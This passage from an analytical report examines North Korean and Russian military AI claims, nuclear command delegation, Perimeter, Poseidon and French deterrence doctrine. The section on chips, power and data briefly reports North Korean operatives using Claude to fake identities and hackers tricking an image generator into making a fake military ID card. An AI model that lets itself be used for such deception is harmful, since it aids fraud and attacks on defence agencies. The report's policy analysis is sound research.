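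The next month he opened the country's annual arms exhibition. Korea Daily's *Not just nukes* says he vowed there to make AI and unmanned systems central to military modernisation, and linked the effort to "great-power status". He also spoke of "special assets" without saying what they were. North Korea showed new nuclear delivery systems around the same time. 38 North's *New Missiles But Fewer Launches, a Missile Sub Reveal* (2026) lists the Hwasong-20, a solid-fuelled intercontinental missile, and a short-range missile with a hypersonic glider, which can steer as it descends.

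The ruling party's congress in February 2026 extended the policy to all the armed forces. QOSHE's *North Korea's Risky Bet on Military AI* (2026) says that every service is now to modernise its equipment and battle plans with AI, including the Strategic Force, which operates the country's long-range missiles. Davenport's *North Korea Seeks Nuclear Recognition for U.S. Talks* (2026) says that at the same congress Kim called nuclear weapons the "backbone" of deterrence and the party promised to build more.

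In September, Kim toured munitions factories and demanded more AI in both offensive and defensive weapons, according to Telyashev's *Ким Чен Ын потребовал усилить внедрение ИИ в вооружениях КНДР* (2026). On 30 October, KCNA reported that he wanted "absolute superiority" in drones and had made high-level AI in unmanned weapons a top priority (AsiaOne, *North Korea's Kim urges drone dominance, greater military AI use*, 2026).

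### Drones

State media have shown the drones hitting targets but have offered no comparable evidence of the AI working. Photographs from March 2025 show a fixed-wing drone diving at a tank-shaped target and exploding. In September that year KCNA presented the Kumsong series, which resembles Russia's Lancet and Israel's Harop, and released unblurred footage of drones striking mock-ups of American armoured vehicles.

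Yu Yong-weon, a South Korean lawmaker on the parliamentary defence committee, told Korea Daily that the Kumsong drones probably have "rudimentary AI" that learns the shapes of targets. Such software compares the drone's camera image with examples from its training and steers towards a match, so it doesn't need a radio link for the final dive. Lim Eul-chul of South Korea's Kyungnam University says AI could keep the drones working while an enemy jams satellite navigation and communications. But a pilot watching a video feed could steer the same dive, so footage of it doesn't show whether the drone used AI. Bruce Bennett of the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, thinks a mixture of human and automatic control is quite possible.

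The October 2026 exhibition was more varied. It included what analysts took to be a stealthy flying-wing drone, and racks of small loitering munitions that looked cheap enough to mass-produce. The mock targets resembled South Korean howitzers, Abrams-type tanks and radar vehicles, all of which are targets in a conventional war. No report describes a nuclear role for any of the drones.

### Rockets and cruise missiles

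On 27 January 2026 North Korea launched upgraded rockets from its 600 mm launcher, which foreign analysts call the KN-25. The rockets are so large and well guided that analysts class them as short-range ballistic missiles. State media said they had a "self-steered precisely guided flight system" that could ignore outside interference, according to 38 North's *North Korea Tests New Theater Launch Platforms* (2026). On 18 February, the day before the party congress opened, munitions workers presented 50 new launchers to Kim, who said the system used AI and could carry a nuclear warhead.

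The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, reports that South Korean military experts guessed that the talk of autonomy meant resistance to jamming. If so, the rockets may contain little AI. Radio jamming does not affect missiles that navigate by their own gyroscopes and accelerometers, and engineers have built such missiles since the 1940s.

Better guidance would also help these rockets more in a conventional role than in a nuclear one. NK Insider's *Regime showcases new nuclear-capable rocket launchers ahead of Party Congress* puts their range at 380 to 400 kilometres, their warhead at 300 to 500 kilograms and their accuracy at 80 to 90 metres, meaning that about half land within that distance of the target. An error of that size hardly matters with a nuclear warhead, but a conventional one would often miss a bunker or a radar. North Korea also appears to have too few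 nuclear warheads to arm all of these rockets. Each new launcher has five tubes, so 50 of them could fire 250 rockets at once. That is about four times the country's estimated stock of nuclear warheads, some of which its other missiles need. The Institute for the Study of War therefore expects most of the launchers to fire conventional rockets.

The next claim came on 26 May, when Kim Jong Un watched tests of ballistic missiles, artillery rockets and a cruise missile with "AI-guided" control. *North Korea tests AI-guided missiles and artillery rockets designed for modern warfare* (Jack Kim, Reuters, 2026) reports that the cruise missile can hit targets 100 kilometres away and will go to artillery units near the border, putting central Seoul within reach. It describes this as apparently North Korea's first public mention of AI in a missile, but overlooks Kim Jong Un's February remarks about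 the 600 mm rockets.

Two South Korean analysts gave Jack Kim modest interpretations of the AI's role. Yang Uk of the Asan Institute for Policy Studies thinks it recognises the target and guides the missile to it. Hong Min of the Korea Institute for National Unification suspects that North Korea upgraded its existing digital guidance by adding automatic target recognition, but says nobody can tell from the report how sophisticated it is. Automatic target recognition is an established technology. It would make the missile more accurate in its last few seconds of flight but wouldn't hide it from radar.

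It is less clear whether this missile can carry a nuclear warhead. WSB-TV's *North Korea says it tested new warheads, technology and navigation* (2026), an Associated Press report, calls it nuclear-capable, while the Reuters report describes it only as a tactical cruise missile. North Korea has other cruise missiles that can carry nuclear or conventional warheads. In the same tests, it fired ballistic missiles with what KCNA called a "special mission warhead", which the Associated Press took to be designed for battlefield nuclear use.

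### The strategic missile of October 2026

North Korea made its boldest claim about military AI on 3 October 2026, the day it fired a missile from the Wonsan area. Kim Yo Jong, the leader's sister and a senior party official, said AI allowed the missile to change course at low altitude, leaving "no way to avoid" an attack. KCNA called the missile part of a "hypersonic strategic weapon system", according to AFP's *North Korea's Kim oversaw launch of missile that uses AI* (2026). North Korea normally uses "strategic" for weapons with a nuclear role.

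A missile that changes course can defeat missile defences because they rely on predicting its path. Once an ordinary ballistic missile's engine stops, gravity and air resistance determine the rest of its path, so a defender can calculate where it will be and send an interceptor there. A missile that pulls out of its dive and glides upwards again will not be at that point. Flying low also helps, because the Earth's curve hides the missile from distant radars. A radar at sea level can detect an object at an altitude of 80 kilometres from more than 1,000 kilometres away, but an object at 20 kilometres from only about 580. Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Нет способа избежать удара* (2026) quotes Kim Yo Jong as saying that whenever North Korea used this wave-like path, the enemy lost track of the missile after the first skip.

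The flight data are consistent with her account, but also with an exaggeration. South Korea tracked the missile for a little over 700 kilometres and Japan for about 680. KCNA reported a hit on a target at sea 1,000 kilometres away, according to Népszava's *Hiperszonikus rakétával kísérletezett Észak-Korea, a mesterséges intelligenciát is bevetették* (2026). Either allied radars missed the last 300 kilometres of the flight or the missile didn't travel as far as KCNA reported. KCNA also published the coordinates of the impact to a precision of about 30 centimetres. Hong Min read this as a sign of confidence, but it doesn't show how accurate the missile was.

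Seoul replied that the allies were well able to detect and intercept the missile and that using AI in this way was not unusual, though it has its own reasons to sound confident. The manoeuvre may not require AI at all. Engineers can program a skipping path before launch, and North Korea had missiles that changed course in flight before it mentioned AI. Machine learning would add something important if onboard software could detect an interceptor and choose a way around it, but no published account of the test shows that it can.

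### If the leader is killed first

South Korea's Kill Chain and Korea Massive Punishment and Retaliation plans call for precision strikes on North Korea's missile launchers and leadership. If Kim alone can order a nuclear launch, one successful strike on him could prevent retaliation even if every missile survived.

North Korea has dealt with this problem in two legal texts that press reports tend to confuse. The older is the nuclear weapons law of September 2022, which provides for a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an enemy attack endangers the command system. The law also lowered the threshold for nuclear use, according to the Heritage Foundation's *North Korea*. Gujarat Samachar's *North Korea mandates automatic nuclear strike if Kim Jong-un is killed* cites South Korean intelligence in attributing the automatic strike provision to a March 2026 amendment, but the 2022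 law already contained it.

The other text is the constitution, whose revision became public in May 2026. Article 89 gives Kim command of the nuclear forces and adds that he "may also delegate authority to use" them to the state nuclear command organisation. The Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea's Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime's Strategic Posture* (2026), which contains the translation, says that North Korea had never mentioned delegation before. It paraphrases the article at one point as saying that Kim "should" delegate, but the translation has "may", and 38 North's *Quick Take* (2026) also describes delegation as optional. Optional delegation suits a ruler who wants to keep personal control for as long as he can, though he would have to delegate before an attack or leave orders for what should happen after one.

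The Institute for the Study of War suggests a second motive. North Korea is spreading its nuclear weapons across more kinds of launcher and moving them around so that they survive. Units hiding in remote areas may lose contact with Pyongyang, and hiding them achieves little if they cannot fire without Kim's order. By August 2026, the institute was describing the whole command structure as increasingly delegated, but it acknowledges that no outsider knows whether Kim would hand over the authority to fire.

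The word "automatically" in the 2022 law could describe either delegating a launch decision or automating it. Other people would make the decision if Kim could not, or software would determine from sensor data that an attack had happened and send the order without human involvement. Officers with standing orders to fire if they learn that the leadership is dead would fit the law's wording, even if no computer were involved.

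No public evidence links AI to North Korea's nuclear command. The Institute for the Study of War attributes the constitutional change entirely to the threat of precision strikes and the dispersal of forces, and mentions AI only among the technologies that Kim wants for defence. The party congress also announced a test run of an "integrated nuclear crisis response system". This is a likely place for any AI in nuclear command, but Davenport gives no indication that the system uses it. North Korea voted against a UN resolution on AI in nuclear command, but that vote isn't evidence of what it has built.

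Article 89 passes the authority to an organisation of people, although Austin Long's idea of an AI that stands in for a distrustful ruler would seem to fit Kim well. North Korea would also have trouble giving an automatic launch system reliable information, so the system might mistake a power cut for an attack. The country has repeatedly failed to launch spy satellites. The early-warning aircraft it unveiled in 2025 is a converted cargo plane, and the International Institute for Strategic Studies in London thinks one would not be enough.

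People could make the same mistake. IntelliNews' *North Korea changes constitution to trigger nuclear strike* reports critics' fear that a cyber operation, a conventional strike or a technical fault could cut the leadership's communications and make nuclear use more likely. But an officer who loses contact with Pyongyang can at least wait and try another line, if standing orders allow it.

### Chips, power and data

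North Korean AI research goes back at least to 1998, when programmers developed Eunbyul, a program that plays Go. 38 North's *North Korea's Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024) warns that secrecy and sanctions make the country's present abilities extremely hard to evaluate. They are almost certainly far behind the AI frontier. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of advanced chips, which sanctions keep from North Korea, and a steady supply of electricity, which it chronically lacks.

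The weapons described above don't need a frontier model. Engineers can use a few ordinary graphics cards to train software that recognises tanks, then run it on a phone-type chip. Obtaining such parts for thousands of drones is harder. Bennett doubts that North Korea can make or buy enough of the electronics, because sanctions cover most of them. Smuggling is possible but expensive. North Korea has illegal income to pay for it, and reportedly stole $2.02 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025 alone.

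North Korea can also use other countries' AI by deception. In August 2025 the American company Anthropic reported that North Korean operatives had used its Claude model to invent identities, pass technical interviews at foreign firms and then do the work. Hackers believed to be from the North Korean group Kimsuky tricked an image generator into producing a fake South Korean military ID card, which they used in an attack on a defence agency. 38 North's *North Korea's Integration of AI Across Cyber, Economic, and Military Domains* (2026) describes this as typical of a government that has long looked for tools with a large effect for their cost. Models run by foreign companies are less suitable for weapons, since the company can close the account. An open-weight model on North Korea's own computers would avoid that risk.

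A shortage of data may limit North Korea's military AI more than anything else. Photographs of South Korean howitzers are easy to find, but guidance engineers need records of real flights against real defences. The war in Ukraine has provided some. According to Ukrainian military intelligence, North Korea sent Russia at least 150 ballistic missiles before August 2025 and promised 120 more, and its latest contingent includes a drone unit of 400 people. South Korea's Defense Intelligence Agency thinks combat data and possible Russian technical help have improved North Korea's 600 mm rockets and other short-range missiles.

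North Korea cannot learn where its enemy's forces are from combat data of this kind. The Institute for the Study of War's *Korean Peninsula Update, July 7, 2026* (2026) judges that North Korea probably lacks the targeting infrastructure for precision strikes. Air bases and headquarters stay in place, so the North can aim at them from a map, but someone has to find a mobile air-defence battery or an aircraft carrier shortly before the missile arrives.

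### What Russia and China can offer

Russia has promised North Korea the most help. Their June 2024 treaty includes cooperation on AI, according to NK Insider's *Overseas experts worry how North Korea might use AI*. Lim says that Russian technology transfers and lessons from the war in Ukraine have given North Korea's AI effort momentum since 2024. Hong Min sees signs of Russian collaboration in the larger warheads and better optical guidance of North Korea's drones. Russian engineers also improved the accuracy of North Korea's ballistic missiles, which had at first performed poorly in Ukraine.

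Russia's help with drones, missiles and combat experience would be valuable even if none of it involved machine learning. Russia is also outside the AI frontier and could not give North Korea a leading model. In June 2025 the Boston Globe's *North Korea gets a weapons bonanza from Russia* reported doubts about how much sensitive technology Russia would be willing to share, particularly for a nuclear-powered submarine.

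China could offer more, since its companies make both AI chips and advanced models. It is also North Korea's main ally and economic lifeline. But there is little public evidence that Beijing has helped it with military AI. China's contribution may be largely unintended, through open-weight models and commercial electronics that traders can carry across the border. The Institute for the Study of War says China and Russia have both obstructed sanctions enforcement, which would make such trade easier.

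### A cheap addition or a way through the defences?

Kim's words mostly support the view that AI is an inexpensive way to improve conventional forces. According to the Russian agency Sputnik's *朝中社：金正恩呼吁加速发展人工智能无人武器装备* (2026), in the speech that KCNA reported on 30 October 2026, he said that North Korea was a nuclear-armed state that was also modernising its conventional weapons fast, and in that context he asked scientists for results in drones and defence AI. The mock howitzers and tanks fit this view, as does Hong Min's description of the drones as low-cost and suitable for mass production. North Korea's conventional equipment is old, and software that lets a cheap drone hit a modern tank costs little for the capability it adds.

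The other view is that AI is meant to ensure that nuclear weapons can still get past South Korean and American defences. There was little evidence for this view until 2026. Since then, North Korea has claimed to use AI in its 600 mm rockets, a cruise missile that may be nuclear-capable, and a strategic missile that supposedly cannot be stopped. According to Davenport's summary of the 2026 American intelligence threat assessment, North Korea is investing in nuclear-capable systems partly to challenge missile defences in the region. *North Korean Leader Deploys 50 New Rocket Launchers* (2026), a news report, describes the country's short-range nuclear-capable weapons as designed to overwhelm missile defences in South Korea.

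AI is probably a minor part of North Korea's effort to get missiles past defences. Missiles can also get through by flying low, changing course or arriving in large numbers. On 20 August 2026 North Korea fired about ten missiles in one day, which South Korea's defence minister thought were 600 mm rockets. If ten rockets in a salvo of 250 carried nuclear warheads, the defenders could not tell which ten and would have to try to stop all 250.

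The same example shows that the two purposes overlap. Conventional rockets act as decoys for nuclear ones, and a cheap drone that destroys a radar helps both get through. Kim said in September 2026 that artillery has two missions, deterrence and fighting a war. Even so, the conventional explanation accounts for more of what North Korea has shown, which is drones hitting vehicles. The nuclear explanation depends mainly on statements about missiles from the Kim family and KCNA, who have an obvious interest in making those missiles sound unstoppable.

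### North Korea and the four-part test

North Korean leader Kim Jong Un has repeatedly mentioned AI since March 2025, and state media have published his words each time.

North Korea also ties AI to a nuclear weapon more directly than Pakistan or India does. Kim Yo Jong said that AI helps a strategic missile evade defences. Neither she nor her brother has said publicly that AI could help an enemy find North Korea's launchers or disable its command. They present AI as something North Korea has, and do not discuss what the United States might do with it.

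Neither of them has described North Korea's lag in AI as a danger. North Korea does lag behind both the United States and South Korea, which is fitting AI to its own drones and air defences. Kim's order to quickly develop "newly-introduced" technology implies that the country has catching up to do, but he gives the changing nature of war as the reason. His silence about any danger is weak evidence that he is unworried, because state media would hardly report that he feared for his nuclear deterrent.

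North Korea has ordered large numbers of drones, added what it calls AI to several missiles and allowed nuclear command to be delegated. Allowing delegation is the clearest response of the three to a fear of losing the deterrent. Outside analysts trace it to South Korea's precision missiles and plans to kill the North's leadership. AI could make those plans more dangerous by helping to locate Kim or his launchers, but no North Korean official has publicly given that as a reason for allowing delegation.

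## Russia's view of AI and strategic stability

Russia has one of the world's two largest nuclear arsenals but is a minor AI power, trailing the United States, the country it most needs to deter. President Vladimir Putin speaks about AI often and gravely, but his concern is usually foreign software and foreign influence rather than missiles. Russian planners have feared a disarming strike for decades, and the current nuclear doctrine describes that danger without mentioning AI.

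### Chips, models and people

In December 2025, an office at the Higher School of Economics, a state university in Moscow, put Russia three to five years behind the United States and China in generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, according to Sokolov's *Kremlin Adapting Western Chips for Military AI*. Sokolov is a Ukrainian military analyst and has reason to stress Russian weakness, but the estimate comes from the website of the Russian office, which monitors how the government carries out its AI plans. Taken literally, it would place Russia somewhere between OpenAI's GPT-3 of 2020 and the first ChatGPT of late 2022. This may be a fair measure of what Russians can build alone, but it probably understates what they can use, since they can download Chinese open-weight models.

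Russia's main obstacle in AI is getting chips. Before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, a Russian company that wanted 10,000 Nvidia processors could order them and rent more capacity from Google or Microsoft, according to T-invariant's *“Sovereign” Means Military* (2025). Russia therefore never seriously tried to make its own. A Wall Street Journal analysis of trade data, carried by the Greek newspaper To Vima, found that Russian imports of AI chips had fallen 84% from their pre-war level. Middlemen can still buy small numbers through China or Central Asia. Russian manufacturers hope to produce 28-nanometre chips by 2030. That technology dates from 2011, and the leading AI companies use 3-nanometre chips.

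Some Russian AI hardware still depends on foreign chips that exporters may not sell to Russia. In December 2025, the Russian manufacturer Delta Computers unveiled what it called Russia's most powerful AI platform, a machine that holds up to 20 Nvidia H200 chips. The company's founder had admitted that "for now, we are on foreign chips". Training a large model on 10,000 H200s would take 500 of these machines, each filled to capacity.

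Russia has its own language models. Kiselev (2026), in *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race*, calls GigaChat, the model of the state-owned bank Sber, a niche product for the domestic market and especially the state sector. He blames Russia's lag in AI on weak property rights and concentrated political power as well as sanctions, and points out that some of the most successful Russian technologists now work abroad. The founder of Yandex, Russia's best-known internet company, set up Nebius, a company in the Netherlands that supplies AI computing power to Microsoft.

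The government is trying to train replacements. Moscow State University planned to admit 72 students to a new AI faculty in September 2026, alongside an AI institute that Putin's younger daughter heads. In *Russia Wants AI Sovereignty. It Has a Chip Problem*, Ostrovsky (2026) doubts that such efforts can make up for the hardware shortage.

The lag matters less at the front in Ukraine, where Russia needs small models on cheap chips. Its V2U drone uses a commercial Nvidia module to navigate without satellites. A drone unit called Rubicon uses AI and intercepted radio signals to locate Ukrainian drone operators, whom Russian artillery then attacks. Russia can evidently use AI to kill people effectively despite being far from the AI frontier, but finding American submarines or stopping American missiles would be much harder.

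### What Putin has said about AI since 2017

In his most famous remark on AI, Putin told students on 1 September 2017 that whoever led in the field would rule the world (Meyer, 2017, *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World*). Many writers quote this as a statement of Russian ambition, but he also said that he did not want anyone to gain a monopoly, which sounds more like the worry of a country that might not come first. He later told Russia's military-industrial commission that whoever mastered military AI faster would have "huge advantages on the battlefield".

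In November 2025 Putin called for a national task force on home-grown AI models, which he described as vital to Russian sovereignty. He argued that language models can sway the views of whole nations (Bryanski, 2025, *Russia's Putin calls for national AI task force*). The security services and armed forces soon had a larger part in the effort. Business Magazine's *Putin Discussed AI Development Measures with Security Council* (2025) reports that AI for national security and defence was the first item at a Security Council meeting that December. The presidential AI commission Putin set up in February 2026 includes the defence minister and the head of the FSB, the domestic security service. Its tasks include analysing the "key risks and threats" that AI poses, according to Meduza (2026).

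Putin's strongest statement came on 10 April 2026, at a government meeting on AI. *Putin orders major AI project* (2026), by the state broadcaster RT, paraphrases him as warning that Russia's sovereignty and very existence depended on keeping pace with global change. The phrase "very existence" has nuclear overtones in Russia, because until 2024 the country's doctrine allowed nuclear weapons in reply to a conventional attack that threatened "the very existence of the state" (Arms Control Association, *Russia Revises Nuclear Use Doctrine*). But the meeting covered AI across national life, from schools to logistics, and the reports of it do not mention nuclear weapons. Putin did mention defence more generally, and *Russia needs to develop its own LLMs to guarantee its progress — Putin*, by the state news agency TASS, quotes him as saying that only with its own language models could Russia "guarantee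 security and defense capabilities".

At a Moscow conference on 26 November 2026, Putin said Russia must never be in a position where outsiders "press a button, and everything stops working", according to Kommersant's *Путин: нельзя допустить использования ИИ против России* (2026). He thought it no less dangerous for foreigners to secretly use a program for their own ends, and he worried that models trained on foreign values would pass those values on to millions of Russians. As an example, he cited the foreign partners who "simply left" and put Russian businesses in difficulty.

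All three dangers come from depending on foreign AI rather than from being behind in it. A country that rented the best American model could have it switched off, a risk it would avoid by running worse models of its own. Putin could therefore tell the April meeting to make good use of open-source AI from abroad. Nobody can switch off a model that Russia has downloaded, although someone might have hidden flaws in it.

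Putin speaks of nuclear weapons with much more confidence than he does of AI. In February 2026, after Russia's last nuclear treaty with the United States had expired, he called developing the country's land, sea and air nuclear forces an "absolute priority" that "guarantees Russia's security", according to the Inquirer's *Putin says developing Russia's nuclear forces 'absolute priority'* (2026). In these speeches, he presents AI as a field in which Russia must catch up, with nuclear weapons keeping it safe in the meantime. He does not suggest that AI could undermine the protection those weapons provide.

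### The dangers in the nuclear doctrine

Russia's nuclear doctrine officially lists the military dangers that deterrence is meant to counter, and AI is not among them. Putin approved the current version on 19 November 2024. The official English text, the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence* (2024), lists ten dangers, including an opponent's missile defences, precise non-nuclear weapons, hypersonic weapons, unmanned combat vehicles, anti-satellite weapons and strike systems in space. Others are political, such as the expansion of alliances and large exercises near Russia's borders. The term "AI" does not appear anywhere in the text.

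AI could still worsen several of the dangers. The table lists some of the doctrine's provisions and how AI might be relevant to them.

| Provision in the doctrine | Possible contribution of AI |
|---|---|
| Missile defences, including those in space | Faster tracking, better sorting of warheads from decoys |
| Precise non-nuclear and hypersonic weapons | Quicker detection of mobile launchers in satellite images |
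| Unmanned combat vehicles | Navigation and attack without a radio link |
| Actions that would disrupt a nuclear response | Finding weaknesses in command software |

The last row comes from a different part of the text, which lists five conditions under which Russia might use nuclear weapons. One is an attack on important state or military infrastructure that would disrupt its nuclear forces' response. A cyber attack on nuclear command would seem to qualify, whether or not the attacker used AI.

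The previous version, from 2020, listed only six dangers. Russia extended the list two years after ChatGPT appeared and still left AI out, which suggests that AI was not a leading concern. But the text does not mention cyber attack by name either, and Russian planners presumably worry about that. The list covers weapons and hostile acts, and leaves out most of the techniques behind them. For example, the entry for precise weapons would include a missile guided by AI.

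Two other conditions for nuclear use depend on warning of an attack. Russia may respond once it has "reliable data" that ballistic missiles are on their way to its territory, or that aircraft, cruise missiles or drones have taken off in large numbers and crossed its border. Because Russia need not wait for the weapons to hit, false signals are especially dangerous to it. Better software might help Russia filter out these signals or help an opponent create them.

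Russia's doctrine allows nuclear use under these conditions but does not require it. In June 2025 Ukrainian drones destroyed strategic bombers on Russian airfields, arguably an attack on infrastructure that the nuclear forces need. Most of Russia's deterrent was untouched, and it did not respond with nuclear weapons.

### Precision strike, missile defence and AI

Since at least 2002, when the United States left the treaty that limited missile defences, Russian officials have warned of a two-stage attack that combines precise conventional weapons with missile defence. The conventional weapons would destroy most of Russia's nuclear forces on the ground, and interceptors would shoot down the few missiles that Russia managed to launch.

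Rough arithmetic, which treats every warhead as a separate target and ignores decoys, shows why the combination of a first strike and missile defence worries Russia more than either alone. If a first strike destroyed 90% of Russia's deployed warheads, about 180 would survive, and America's interceptors could engage only 11. At 99%, 18 would survive, and the same interceptors could engage more than half. Missile defence that is almost useless against an intact force could therefore matter a good deal against the few warheads left after a strike. AI might help an attacker get from 90% to 99%, because the last tenth would consist largely of weapons that are hidden or on the move.

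Dmitry Stefanovich and Petr Topychkanov, two Russian specialists on these questions, work at IMEMO, a research institute of the Russian Academy of Sciences. Both spoke at the Islamabad conference where Pakistan's General Mirza spoke. According to the summary in the CISS proceedings, Stefanovich warned that space, cyber and hypersonic capabilities were eroding arms control, and Topychkanov cautioned against bringing AI into nuclear decisions. *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*, a 2020 SIPRI study that Topychkanov wrote with Saalman and others, had argued that a state might take destabilising steps merely because it believed a rival's AI could defeat its retaliation.

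Russian planners already assume that the United States wants to find Russia's launchers and has satellites to look for them. AI adds to this fear by making it harder to know how close the Americans are to succeeding. Planners may then prepare for the worst, as Soviet and Russian planners did in response to American missile defences that never worked very well. Still, the warning that merely believing the United States can find the launchers could be destabilising is a general one, and it does not show that Russia's leaders believe this.

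A more alarmed Russian view comes from the war in Ukraine. In January 2026 Yuri Baluyevsky, a former chief of the General Staff, and the defence analyst Ruslan Pukhov published an article on digital war in the journal *Russia in Global Affairs*. By Sokolov's account, they are writing about conventional war and argue that constant surveillance has turned the battlefield into a "total extermination zone" in which a tank is more a target than a weapon. In principle, surveillance could also make a mobile missile launcher a target, but the drones that watch the front fly from a few dozen kilometres away, whereas an opponent would have to follow launchers deep inside Russia mostly from space.

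### Perimeter and Poseidon

Russia inherited Perimeter, a partly automated system that the Soviet Union brought into service in the mid-1980s. It addresses one danger in the doctrine, an attack that kills the leaders before they can order retaliation. Outsiders know about the system mainly from retired Soviet officers and engineers, above all Valery Yarynich, a colonel who described it after the Cold War.

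By these accounts, the leadership would activate Perimeter in a crisis. Sensors would then monitor for the light, shock and radiation of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, while the system checked whether its links to the General Staff still worked. If the sensors had detected explosions and the links had failed, authority would pass to a small crew in a deep bunker. The crew could launch rockets that carried radio transmitters instead of warheads. As they flew over the country, these rockets would broadcast the launch order to the surviving missiles. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter was still on duty. Russia has kept secret how it has changed the system since then.

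Perimeter, as described here, does not require advanced AI. It checks a few conditions that its designers fixed in advance. It does not learn from data, estimate whether an ambiguous signal is real or choose targets, and according to Yarynich, people make the final decision. An AI that judged for itself whether Russia was under attack would be much riskier. Perimeter may even reduce the need for such an AI, because leaders who trust that retaliation will follow their deaths have less reason to launch on the first warning.

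Poseidon, the nuclear-powered torpedo, is a response to missile defence. Putin unveiled it in March 2018 among several weapons he presented as ways around American defences, and in late 2025 he said it had reached an important stage of development that year. People decide whether to launch it and where to send it, but it has to steer itself because nobody could guide it by radio under an ocean. Its likely targets are coastal cities and ports, which do not move. To reach them, it has to track its own position, keep its depth and avoid the seabed. Ordinary torpedoes and cruise missiles have steered themselves for decades with much simpler software than a language model. Engineers may have added machine learning to help Poseidon avoid obstacles or pursuers, though there is no public evidence of this.

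Russia may be planning to put newer AI into its nuclear forces. Sokolov writes that the state armaments programme for 2027–2036 explicitly prioritises this, and sees a risk of experiments with AI in nuclear command. The Kremlin's announcement is less explicit. TASS's *Russia plans to widely use AI technologies in weapons systems* (2025) reports that the programme will make wide use of new technologies, including AI, and in the next sentence lists priority areas, beginning with strategic nuclear forces. Both statements would be true even if all the AI went into drones and the nuclear forces received new missiles.

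Russia's defence minister, Andrei Belousov, said AI would help "commanders and officers at all levels" to make decisions, according to TASS's *Introduction of AI technologies in military requires special attention — Russian minister* (2025). Taken literally, this includes nuclear commanders, but he was speaking about the armed forces as a whole. Russia's nuclear doctrine reserves the decision on nuclear use for the president and requires centralised command. Russia nonetheless voted in November 2025 against a UN resolution on AI in nuclear command, according to Klare's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (2025).

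### Does a large arsenal make the gap easier to bear?

Russia's variety of nuclear forces surely protects it in the short run against a single advance in AI. An attacker would have to disable its silos, mobile launchers, submarines and bombers at nearly the same time. A breakthrough in reading satellite images might expose the mobile launchers, but it would do little to expose submarines and would add nothing to the threat to silos, whose locations the United States already knows. Neither Pakistan nor North Korea could withstand the failure of one part of its forces as well as Russia could.

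Russia's mix of silos, submarines and mobile launchers offers less protection if a single failure can affect all of them. Missiles in silos survive only if Russia launches them before enemy warheads arrive, which requires early warning and a working chain of command. Submarines and mobile launchers also need a launch order. An AI-assisted attack on the command network could therefore help an attacker more than any number of better sensors. Russia's backup command system, Perimeter, is meant to guard against such an attack.

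Russia must also keep replacing its weapons. According to the Kyiv Post, Putin says that 95% of Russia's strategic nuclear forces are modern, a higher share than in any other nuclear power. But the Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that the navy received its newest missile submarine in 2025, a year late, and that sanctions prevent the Votkinsk plant, which makes the Oreshnik intermediate-range missile, from obtaining some computer-controlled machine tools. At present, Russia's technological weakness probably harms its nuclear forces more by hampering weapons production than by leaving them vulnerable to American AI.

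Over a longer period, the answer depends on how much military advantage a lead in AI provides. Pimpale, who expects AI to make weapons research much cheaper, thinks a state with a large enough lead could build the means to disarm a major nuclear power in two to five years. Russia's estimated lag is already about that long, at three to five years. If AI improves weapons slowly, Russia can tolerate such a lag, because it can add decoys, missiles and unusual delivery systems in the meantime. If AI transforms military production within a few years, even a very large arsenal could begin to look vulnerable, and Russia would have few chips of its own to help it catch up.

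The forum essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* describes a different hypothetical end for Russia, in which its arsenal survives but its economy withers. This scenario is closer to what Putin talks about. Russia cannot use its warheads to stop foreign companies from withdrawing their software or to bring back engineers who have emigrated.

### Russia and the four-part test

Putin and his ministers name AI constantly, and since late 2025 they have treated it as a matter of national security.

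Official Russian statements seldom connect AI with nuclear weapons. The armaments programme comes closest, mentioning AI and the strategic nuclear forces in neighbouring sentences, but it presents AI as something Russia intends to use, not as a threat to its deterrent. The doctrine mentions missile defence and precision weapons, both of which AI could improve, but not AI itself. Topychkanov, a state-linked expert, does connect AI with nuclear weapons, in warnings that apply to any nuclear-armed state.

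Russia is more candid about its lag in AI than Putin's rhetoric suggests. The Higher School of Economics has published its estimate of the gap with the United States and China. Tatarstan's Ministry of Digitalization notes in *Ilya Nachvin discusses the launch of a large-scale AI development programme* (2026) that Russia ranked only 30th in an international index. Putin says that the country's existence depends on keeping up, as strong a statement as any leader of the seven states covered so far has made. He fears that Russia will lose control of its economy, its information and its values, but he has not said in these speeches that it could lose its ability to retaliate.

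Russia has created a commission, ordered a national plan and promised to use AI widely in new weapons. At the November 2026 conference, Putin proposed extending the national AI strategy to 2036, according to Izvestia. AI did not prompt the changes in Russia's nuclear forces. In 2018, when the most capable AI systems could barely write a coherent paragraph, Putin announced Poseidon and the other unusual weapons, which were a response to American missile defence.

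## France and Britain on AI and nuclear deterrence

French and British officials openly worry about falling behind in AI, but they seldom relate this concern to their nuclear weapons. The contrast is clearest in France, whose armed forces have warned since 2018 that the country could lose its military standing if it neglects AI. Yet when President Emmanuel Macron ordered more nuclear warheads in March 2026, he did not mention AI. Britain relies more on American suppliers than France does, and it carries its nuclear weapons only on submarines.

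### French fears of a downgrade

French defence documents often use the word *déclassement*, which means a loss of rank. In 2018 the armed forces' joint doctrine centre warned that France risked "a major operational downgrade" if it could not gain the advantages AI was likely to bring. The warning appears in *French thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (Fayet, 2023), a survey of French writing by a researcher at the institute Ifri. The centre was concerned about armed automated systems in the hands of terrorists or rival powers, and did not discuss nuclear weapons.

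The government has since used stronger language in the *Revue nationale stratégique 2025* (2025), its main statement of defence strategy. It says that a delay in acquiring new technologies, AI in particular, could bring a major strategic downgrade for France and its European allies. This passage is about France's place as an industrial and military power beside the United States and China, although "strategic" often means nuclear in military writing. The government adds that the danger applies especially to support for military operations. Elsewhere in the review, it discusses the use of AI in targeting and cyber attacks, and how it helps weaker states and armed groups catch up.

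The review's summary of nuclear doctrine does not mention AI. In one paragraph, the government says that keeping nuclear weapons on both submarines and aircraft protects France's deterrent against an unforeseen breakthrough in air defence, missile defence or submarine detection. AI could contribute to any of these, but the argument for having both kinds of force is the same whatever causes the breakthrough. That may be one reason French planners feel little need to single out AI.

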